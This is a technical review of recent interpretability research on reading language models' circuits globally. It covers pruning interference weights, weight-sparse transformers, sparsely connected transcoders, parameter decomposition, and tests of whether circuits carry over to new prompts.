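A better score might allow more pruning, so the researchers used a random sample of 7,765 weights to estimate how many are helpful. In the sample, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and about 13% had no measurable effect. Among weights with a measurable effect, only about 55% had a positive average. However, the helpful effects were larger, adding up to about 13 times the total of the harmful ones. If we count only weights whose helpfulness is statistically distinguishable from zero, the helpful share is still in the tens of percent.

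Keeping every helpful weight is a very strict requirement, because many of them barely matter. The researchers also estimated how many weights would preserve most of the "helpfulness mass", the sum of all the positive values:

| What to keep | Share of virtual weights | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight with positive average helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million |
| 99% of the helpfulness mass | 13.6% | 45 million |
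| 90% of the helpfulness mass | 2.43% | 8 million |

Even the smallest of these sets has 8 million connections, nearly three times the original model's 2.9 million parameters. It might still be easier to understand than the original model if each connection had a clear meaning, because each original parameter takes part in many computations. But the estimate adds up effects measured one weight at a time, and removing the other 97% together could have a different effect.

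### Why finding the interference is not enough

Interference was a large part of Anthropic's original reason for studying single prompts with attribution graphs. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying and removing it is necessary for reading a model's general circuits, but not sufficient. Without this step, a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions" would look like part of a circuit. But tens of millions of helpful connections remain after the interference is gone, even in a model with a single layer.

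They blame this mostly on the basis, meaning the choice of units that the weights connect. The same model can need many connections in one basis and few in another. For instance, tokens that end a word are usually followed by tokens that begin one. With 1,000 word-ending tokens and 2,000 word-beginning tokens, expressing this rule in terms of individual tokens would take two million weights. Adding an intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" would reduce that to 3,000, one for each token. All two million weights may be helpful, so a filter for interference should not remove them. A similar problem arises when a transcoder splits one role among many features, because each feature has its own connections.

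Judging by helpfulness, pruning by effectiveness already performs about as well as possible. A set of 13.6% of the weights would preserve 99% of the helpfulness mass, and pruning by effectiveness to 15% of the weights loses 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. The researchers therefore suspect that no way of scoring individual weights will do much better.

I think this part of the argument is less certain. The 90% estimate is consistent with a much smaller model, but the researchers couldn't test this because computing helpfulness for every weight required too much compute. They also report that effectiveness gives similar results to expected attribution, the basis of ERA, and learned scores clearly outperformed ERA in the toy model. Learning scores for the one-layer transformer in the same way would show whether choosing weights together allows more pruning than choosing them one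 by one.

The case for a better basis also remains a conjecture until someone finds one. The current basis is flawed, since several of the transcoder's features still respond to unrelated things and the four attention heads probably do too. But some of the density may come from language itself rather than the basis. Next-token prediction depends partly on how often particular tokens follow each other, and many of these frequencies may be separate facts that no rule summarises. In that case, even the best basis would leave a long list of connections.

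### What a one-layer model can show about larger ones

The study shows that training can produce large connections that only do harm, and that a virtual weight's size is an unreliable guide to its importance. Larger transformers also pass information between many units through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so we should expect interference in them too. The study's percentages are much less likely to hold for larger models, because they depend on the number of units, the width of the stream and the amount of training. This model's loss was still falling when training stopped.

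With only one MLP, the model also has no connections from one transcoder feature to another. These connections, such as the one from "Texas" to "say Austin", matter most in attribution graphs of larger models. In a deep model, such a connection affects the output through many later features and heads, so its effectiveness is harder to estimate. Normalization adds to the difficulty because removing one weight can change the denominator and so affect every other path.

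The computation required also grows quickly. Measuring helpfulness for every weight was impractical even with 331 million weights, and a large transcoder has far more pairs of features than that. Turner and colleagues say that neither of their measures scales well to the largest models, except for effects on the logits. They also say that substitutes that require less computation, such as ERA and TWERA, need further development.

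An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives some idea of how useful TWERA is in larger models. It used ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where inhibiting only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only texts that activate each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features with the highest TWERA scores. The connections therefore contain some information about what a feature does, but with only ten groups the size of the improvement is uncertain.

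## Training for connections that can be read globally

Pruning the one-layer transformer still left millions of helpful connections, too many for anyone to read. An alternative is to reward sparse connections during training. Researchers have tried this with a language model, with cross-layer transcoders, and with a method that splits an existing model's weights into parts. If this works, people can read the trained object's global circuit. But an ordinary model may compute differently, because the training favours a sparse mechanism even where the ordinary model's is dense.

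### Language models with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The procedure adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. After each update, keep only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero.
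2. Begin with all entries and reduce the number steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target.
3. Limit activations too, so that about a quarter of the values at each location are nonzero.

The OpenAI researchers left one part of the model dense, a table with a score for every pair of consecutive tokens. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store how often one token follows another.

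They then looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In these circuits, a node is a neuron, one dimension of an attention head's query, key or value, or one dimension of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a single nonzero weight. For each task, they learned which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, and they fixed all other nodes at their average activation.

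The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged task performance. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

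Global reading also requires finding such a circuit without knowing the task. Gao and colleagues are optimistic about doing this for the quotation-mark circuit, because its main units have only 41 edges in total. A circuit that counts nested brackets uses units with 283 edges, plus another 1,217 on units left out of the simplified description, so they expect it would be difficult to trace without task data.

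However, the bracket circuit did predict behaviour on new inputs. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may use the same mechanism, though other ways of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.

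*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights instead of task circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. This is closer to a global reading, because one weight can take part in many circuits.

The approach takes too much compute to be practical for large models. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and they have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" value from double to single and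 translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These tests suggest that the dense model represents the same information, but they don't show that it connects the representations in the same way.

### Small circuits that the full model does not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained weight-sparse models on short stories to check these results. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three language tasks. On the third, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models did. The circuits looked interpretable, but he found several signs that they didn't match what the full model was doing.

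He first invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. This shows that pruning can create a behaviour as well as isolate one. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

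In the "he" or "she" circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended evenly to every word. The circuit still worked because the values the head copied were large only at names. In other circuits, some nodes changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names after pruning.

Drori's most telling test used sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her", to match the first name. He pruned only on sentences whose two names differ in gender, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different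 random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, which means they used the second name instead.

Normalization explains part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up what is left, so a few nodes can have much more influence than they had in the full model. When Drori froze the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender sentences in a large model but worse in a smaller one, so normalization can't be the whole explanation.

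Drori's results apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits only with a qualification, because he replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes come from other inputs. Drori blames the pruning method, not the sparse training. The full sparse model's weights can still be read, but a small circuit extracted from them has to be tested separately.

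### Transcoders with few connections

Drori had earlier tried to obtain sparse connections for an existing model, Pythia-70M. In *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025), he trained cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the attention layers, together with a mask that determines which features may connect. In simplified form, the activations of the features in a later dictionary $d$ are

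$$\tilde{f}_d = \sigma\left(\sum_u (M_{ud} \odot V_{ud})\, \tilde{f}_u\right)$$

where $u$ runs over the earlier dictionaries, $V_{ud}$ contains the virtual weights, $M_{ud}$ is the mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. A zero in the mask cuts that connection on every input.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the dictionaries in the usual way, on the original model's activations.
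2. Run them again with the mask, so that each feature receives input only from the earlier features it may connect to.
3. Adjust the dictionaries and the mask to reduce the reconstruction error of both runs, the difference between the two runs, and the number of connections.

The first run is meant to tie the features to the original model. If Drori had trained only the masked version, it could have learned to produce the same activations by a different mechanism.

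Masking can remove interference between features that are never active together. It can also keep negative connections, whereas ERA and TWERA give effective inhibition a low score. In a version where the median feature had about 100 incoming connections, many features and connections made sense. One feature, for example, responded to capitalised words after "of", but it had 169 incoming connections, which is a lot to read.

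The reconstruction error was high and many features were never active, so Drori draws few conclusions. He doubts that the connections reveal much more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries would, and expects a clear benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature. Feature splitting makes that difficult, because a later feature that depends on whether the text mentions an animal may require separate connections from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat". Like an attribution graph, the masked version takes its attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

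### A transcoder that skips a step

Even a transcoder that reconstructs every activation perfectly can have the wrong circuit. Researchers demonstrated this with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ and every input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

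The second layer combines them in one neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If both pairs differ, two of the first-layer neurons equal 1, so $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. When pushed hard enough to use few features, it reconstructed both layers perfectly but had no active features in the second. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the combinations that make the expression true and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders, each trained to reconstruct one layer, did find the second step. The network does use that step, since cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the network.

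The training objective favours the shortcut because once a feature is active, writing to further layers adds little to the sparsity penalty. In the version Anthropic used, the penalty depends on the length of the combined decoder vector, so one feature contributing equally to four layers incurs only twice the penalty of a feature contributing to one, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

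A global map of this transcoder would be sparse, readable and the same on every input, but it would leave out the intermediate step. A lookup table is unusually easy to learn with only 16 inputs, so the same shortcut may not work on larger problems. The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

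The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B continues the text of a common software licence with "sell". Single-layer transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested pure memorisation. The steering results favour the single-layer explanation, though nobody knows Gemma's true circuit. The same bias could exaggerate the direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin" in cross-layer graphs.

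### Which transcoder features correspond to the model's own neurons

A global map is also less informative if retraining the transcoder would produce a different map. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the MLP neurons of the models they were trained on. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

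In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. But they were active so often that they accounted for 58–83% of all feature activations. In attribution graphs, they also made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder but one. They were less common in early layers.

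The researchers then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match, and just under half of these were neuron features. Most features in a very large dictionary, and their virtual weights, may therefore depend on the training run. Neuron features accounted for a smaller share of activations in these transcoders than in the public Gemma ones, so the figures depend on how a transcoder is trained.

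Another test compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together only about 0.05. This suggests that connections through neuron features are more likely to reflect the original computation. The test doesn't show how the features behave under larger interventions.

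Transcoder features have some advantages over neurons for reading circuits. Their weaker activations are easier to interpret, and they are better at isolating specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. Such features may be useful for describing the text even if the MLP doesn't compute with them. Results for cross-layer transcoders are preliminary, but in two of them, features that wrote more to later layers tended to match neurons less closely, which is consistent with the skipped step in the Boolean network.

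### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by dividing the model's own weights into parts instead of replacing the MLPs with a different kind of function. It looks for a division in which each input needs only a few parts. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), used parts that could each span the whole model, which takes a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) used smaller parts and tested them with random ablations. The newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the ablations that do the most damage.

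Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each term $U_c V_c^{T}$, which they call a subcomponent, reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. The remainder $\Delta$ ensures that the parts add up exactly to the original matrix. Training then repeats these steps:

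1. A second neural network gives every subcomponent an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. The method multiplies every subcomponent by a value between its $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may keep any share of its strength. The remainder always counts as unimportant.
3. It chooses these values at random in some runs, and in others searches for the values that change the model's output most.
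4. It adjusts the subcomponents and importances to keep the output close to the original in both cases. Penalties reduce the total importance, discourage subcomponents that are needed very often, and keep the remainder small.

In a comment on Drori's replication, one of the developers of parameter decomposition explains why the ablations vary. If a method always removes everything outside the circuit, the circuit can omit parts whose effects cancel, which is the kind of cancellation Arora and colleagues warn about. VPD instead requires the output to stay the same when it removes only some of the unimportant parts, so two parts that cancel both count as important.

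This requirement also helps combine explanations of different prompts. If the model handles one prompt with any set of units that contains A, and another with any set that contains B, then it handles both with the union of A and B. Ordinary per-prompt circuits don't guarantee this, because adding the second prompt's units could disrupt a cancellation that the first prompt's circuit depends on.

VPD found about 10,000 active subcomponents in the model, of which an average token needed 205. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of them, all without the remainder. The last column shows how far through its original training the model had the same loss:

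| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random partial ablation | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents marked as needed preserve only the performance the model had after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also doesn't fully meet its own requirement of robustness to ablation. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful ablation, the divergence from the original output was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but the union argument still holds only approximately.

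VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same prediction quality when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared with matched objectives, though VPD still did better when the test differed from the training objective. VPD also showed less feature splitting, but some of its subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

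They also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. This is only a proof of concept, but it tests the original model directly, which can't be done by reading a transcoder's connections. In their announcement, *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), they call the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models, but they haven't yet shown that it works on one.

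Unlike transcoders, VPD can also decompose attention layers. In one example, a query subcomponent active on some forms of "to be" combines with a key subcomponent to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Researchers can calculate part of this interaction from the weights alone. The subcomponents are the same for every input, but most of the connections between them still have to be traced on particular prompts, so Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs to find out how subcomponents produce a particular answer.

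## Testing whether a structure carries over to new inputs

Claiming that a structure is general means predicting how it will behave on prompts that weren't used to find it, whether the structure came from merged graphs, clustered prompts, grouped features or weights. To test the prediction, researchers can fix the structure and its supposed role on one set of prompts, write down what it should do on another set, then check whether it is active there and whether intervening on it has the expected effect. It matters that they write the prediction first, because someone who has already seen the new prompts can usually find a description of the structure that fits them.

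### Addition features outside arithmetic

The "_6 + _9" feature from Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 is a good candidate for such a test because its role on sums, promoting answers that end in 5, is so precise. Lindsey and colleagues looked at other texts where the feature is active. Many contained no written sum, but there was often a hidden one:

| Text | Hidden sum | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| Table of astronomical measurements | A start at minute 6, plus the usual duration of 38–39 minutes | 45 |
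| Column of rising costs | About 26 thousand plus about 9 thousand | 35 thousand |
| Citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding | 1995 |

The graph for the citation contained five recognisable features from the simpler addition graphs. It also had features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

If the feature plays the same role in the citation as it does on sums, replacing it with "_9 + _9" should change the last digit from 5 to 8, because 9 + 9 = 18. When the researchers made this swap, Haiku changed the year from 1995 to 1998. Merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce that particular wrong year. Suppressing the feature also changed the answer, mainly through the sum features it activates, since its direct effect on the output was weak.

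However, the number of cases is small. Lindsey's group found the texts by looking where the feature was active, so we don't know how often such a hidden sum fails to activate it. They also don't report how many of the texts contain a plausible sum, and the published intervention covers only one citation. A stronger test would start with many citations whose volume numbers and founding years should activate the feature, then count how often it is active. The graph also doesn't explain how Haiku recognises that a citation requires addition.

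Even when the lookup step carries over to a new input, the model can use the result differently. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push Haiku toward outputting "9", but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result, and Haiku correctly outputs 27. This result is consistent with the claim that the features for 4 + 5 compute 9, but not with the claim that they make the model answer "9".

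In their study of rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes activates features for the word that will end the second line, such as "rabbit", at the line break before that line. To test more inputs, they activated the "rabbit" features, and "green" features from another poem, at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the original poem, steering worked only at the line break, as they had predicted from the graph. But they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated, so the injections show that Haiku can use such a plan in most poems, but not that it usually makes one.

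### Shared heads for instructions and examples

A prompt can ask for a capital city with an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", or with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same attention heads represent the task in both cases. It covers 17 simple tasks in 13 models and reports its main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

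To find the heads, they converted each head's output directly into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. On prompts about capitals, the top tokens for some heads were words like "cities", which describe the task, rather than answers like "Tokyo". They call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words that describe the task. It qualifies for a prompting style, such as instructions or examples, if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. On prompts that the model answered correctly, an average of 73% of a task's heads qualified for both instructions and examples.

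The 10% threshold is low, since a head can count as shared even if it names the task on only a tenth of the prompts in each style. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, while similar tasks had many in common, but the word lists account for some of this. The lists for naming a park's country and a landmark's country are nearly the same, so many of the same heads will qualify for both.

The patching experiment doesn't have this problem. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many instruction prompts and, separately, over many example prompts. They then inserted each average into bare prompts like "Japan:", which the model had answered incorrectly because nothing specified the task. An average over many countries carries information about the task but not the answer for Japan. Averages from both styles raised accuracy by similar amounts, whereas an average from a related task,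 such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. This shows that the heads carry a similar signal in both styles, which is a stronger result than the 73% overlap. It is also more specific than the overlap, because one head can serve several tasks. Head 25 in layer 16 gives "cities" on questions about capitals but "companies" on questions about who makes a product.

The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks they are only a small part of the mechanism. Earlier researchers found that function vectors, another kind of task representation, come from mostly different heads when the prompt gives instructions than when it gives examples. A model may therefore use the same heads for one part of its mechanism in both prompt styles and different heads for another part.

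Yang and colleagues also used the heads to explain errors. Prompts that the model answered incorrectly activated fewer of the heads, and activated them more weakly. Strengthening the heads corrected the answers to some of these prompts. In one case, given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the car's maker, Dodge. North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and prompts with this ambiguous example activated the country-naming heads more strongly and the maker-naming heads more weakly. The researchers had found the heads using correct answers, so these tests extend the claim to errors.

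### Features shared across languages

Translating a prompt changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning. Lindsey's group asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then drew diagrams with language-independent groups of features for the operation (finding an antonym), the word "small", and the answer. Of the 27 features in these groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Counting only the features that appear in every graph would therefore miss half of those active on all three prompts.

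They then replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. In all three languages, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language. They set the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, though the answer changed at about four times in every language. The similar threshold is evidence that the three languages share a mechanism, but the strength needed is a reason for caution. The graphs also omit an important step, because the antonym features act partly by changing where attention heads attend.

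To test more than one sentence, the researchers compared the features active in a paragraph with those active in its translation. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline, because any two paragraphs share some features, such as those for punctuation. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, mainly in the middle layers, and the difference was larger in Haiku than in a smaller model.

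Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, studied whether this sharing depends on the training data. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with an English share between 20% and 90%, and trained a cross-layer transcoder for each. They then measured how evenly each feature is active across the languages. If $A_l$ is the number of text sequences in language $l$ that activate the feature, its score is

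$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l, \qquad p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_k A_k}$$

A feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in all five languages, 0.43 if it is active equally often in only two, and 0 if it is active in only one. The average score, weighted by how often each feature is active, was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This pattern held for every mixture and for a model trained without English, but it did not appear in models with only four layers.

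The score shows that features recur across languages, but a feature can recur without responding to the same meaning. For example, a feature for digits could score 1. The baseline of unrelated paragraphs addresses this problem. Harrasse and colleagues also built attribution graphs for individual sentences, such as one about the four seasons, and found shared groups of features in the middle layers. These groups are closer to a shared circuit, but the finding depends on chosen examples.

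Their interventions changed the output in the predicted direction, but often not by the predicted amount. They switched off one language's late-layer features and activated another's, using values from the translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or searching for the right intervention strength. Like Haiku, the new models had early features that indicate the output language after an opening quotation mark, as in the antonym prompts, but these features weren't consistently present on other prompts.

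### How often features recur by chance

Suppose a group of five features appears in one prompt's graph and later appears in another's. If the features are independent and each is active on a share $p$ of prompts, all five will be active together on a share $p^5$:

| Each feature is active on | All five are active together on | Expected cases in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts | One prompt in ten billion | 0.0000001 |
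| 10% of prompts | One prompt in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 50% of prompts | About 3% of prompts | 31 |

Recurrence of common features is therefore weak evidence even when they have nothing to do with each other.

The one-in-ten-billion figure for rare features applies only to a group chosen in advance. A prompt with 100 active features contains about 75 million groups of five. If each feature is active on 1% of prompts, comparing all these groups with 1,000 other prompts should produce seven or eight matches by chance. A researcher who searches for any group that recurs will find some and may mistakenly quote the one-in-ten-billion figure for them.

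A bigger problem is that features aren't independent. Imagine that 1% of prompts are about US geography and that each of the five features is active on 90% of those prompts and never elsewhere. Each feature is then active on 0.9% of all prompts, so if they were independent, all five would be active together on about 6 prompts in 100 billion. But if the features respond to geography without influencing each other, all five will be active on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the geography prompts. That is about 6 in 1,000 of all prompts, a hundred million times the prediction. The calculation correctly rules out independence, but the features are active together because they share a topic, not because they form a circuit. Feature splitting can have a similar effect by producing several features that respond to nearly the same thing.

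A better comparison uses many random groups of five features, drawn from the same layers and with similar activation rates. The researcher counts how often each group recurs on the same prompts. If the original group recurs no more often than the random ones, its features are probably just common. The random groups also have to match the original on topic to rule out the geography explanation.

Shuffling controls for the topic more directly. The researcher randomly reassigns each feature's activations among the prompts on a topic. This preserves how often the feature is active on that topic but removes any connection between features on individual prompts. In the geography example, all five features would still be active together on about 59% of the geography prompts after shuffling, so an observed figure of 59% wouldn't suggest a circuit. If the observed figure were 85%, something beyond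 the topic would have to connect the features. It might still be a shared word or near-duplicate features, which only further tests can rule out.

### Different circuits for the same task

A structure can also pass every test of faithfulness without being the only one that does. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the same task with as few edges in common as possible. They learned which component-level edges to keep by gradient descent. The circuit had to give the right answers with all other edges set to zero, and the rest of the model had to do badly without it. For each new circuit, they added a penalty on edges that earlier ones had used:

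$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ contains all the edges, $R$ contains those already used, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the new circuit keeps edge $e$.

On IOI, one circuit had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmark tasks were at least 91% accurate and had overlaps of 5–11%. Across 20 searches on IOI, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

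Chen and colleagues explain this by the number of ways to combine edges. If each edge adds a small contribution to the output, many different sets will have nearly the same total, and the answer stays the same as long as the right name still scores highest. Suppose six edges each contribute 2 and the right answer needs a total of 6. Any three of them are enough, which gives 20 different three-edge circuits. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, including approximately linear addition of contributions, circuits with little overlap exist. Makou and colleagues cite related evidence from an exhaustive search of much smaller networks trained on Boolean functions, which found many valid explanations for the same network.

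These results are good evidence that being small and faithful doesn't make a circuit *the* mechanism, but weaker evidence that the model normally runs many separate mechanisms. Removing the first IOI circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The second circuit therefore works on its own, but not in the full model with only the first circuit removed.

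The edges they share may explain this. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so 96 is about twice what we'd expect by chance. Twenty random sets would almost never have an edge common to all of them, but these 20 shared 11 despite a penalty on overlap. Independence isn't quite the right comparison here either, but that couldn't plausibly explain such a large gap. Those 11 edges were more than 90% accurate on their own, which suggests that the sets have a common core.

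The researchers reduced this core to a chain of three edges, from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output, which was still 86.7% accurate. But the head receives no input for its queries or keys, so it spreads its attention evenly. It may lower the score of every name it copies, which would affect the giver's name most because that name appears twice. If so, the circuit solves IOI with a rule that the full model may not use, much like Drori's pruned pronoun circuits.

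Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is unnecessary. When they banned all three edges, their search found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but it found good ones for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. However, the position of the right name is fixed within each order, so a circuit for one order can pick the right name by position alone. Each order alone may be an easier task that doesn't require the core.

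How much circuits vary also depends on what they have to reproduce. With another method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Some of the variation therefore comes from a lenient test. Some also comes from details that don't matter to the task, since changing only the names in the prompts made EAP select different edges.

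### Tests for a claim of reuse

Suppose a researcher finds a step on the Dallas prompt that identifies the state, and claims that the model uses it for questions about state capitals in general. Rephrasing the question tests whether the step depends on the original wording, such as the opening "Fact:". Changing the city tests whether it depends on a memorised fact about Dallas. The researcher should vary both, because each test alone leaves the other explanation open. The researcher should also hold out some of these prompts when forming the groups and choosing the thresholds. Otherwise the structure may fit only because the researcher selected it to fit.

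The claim also needs testing on prompts where the structure should be inactive, to rule out a structure that is active on almost everything. Li and Subramani found that their component circuits for IOI and Boolean logic in Gemma 2 were identical, so the "IOI circuit" would have recurred on every IOI prompt without being specific to the task. The most informative prompts are near misses, such as "Dallas is a city in the state of", which should activate "Texas" but not "say a capital".

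Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on features for knowing an answer, which they had found on a question about Michael Jordan. When they asked Haiku to name a paper by a little-known researcher, the features were inactive, as expected, and Haiku said it couldn't name one. When they asked about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher, several of the features were weakly active, and Haiku named a paper he didn't write. Inhibiting the features strongly enough made Haiku refuse instead, so the features helped explain an error on a new prompt.

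Interventions can rule out features that are active at the right time but have no effect. The researcher should predict how the answer will change, such as from "Austin" to "Sacramento", not just that it will change. Predicting the size of the change helps rule out effects that appear only because the intervention pushes the model far outside its normal range. In the experiments on familiar and unfamiliar names, Lindsey's group needed intervention strengths well above the features' usual activations. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Michael Jordan question also did not make Haiku refuse. The group concluded that it had probably found only part of the mechanism.

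A path can also matter even when corrupting it has no effect. If either of two paths can supply the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Restoring either path in a corrupted run would reveal its role. If the answer requires both paths, restoring one alone does nothing, and corrupting them one at a time is more informative. Removing any one of Chen's three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. It is therefore safer to test both corruption and restoration, and to remove units in combination.

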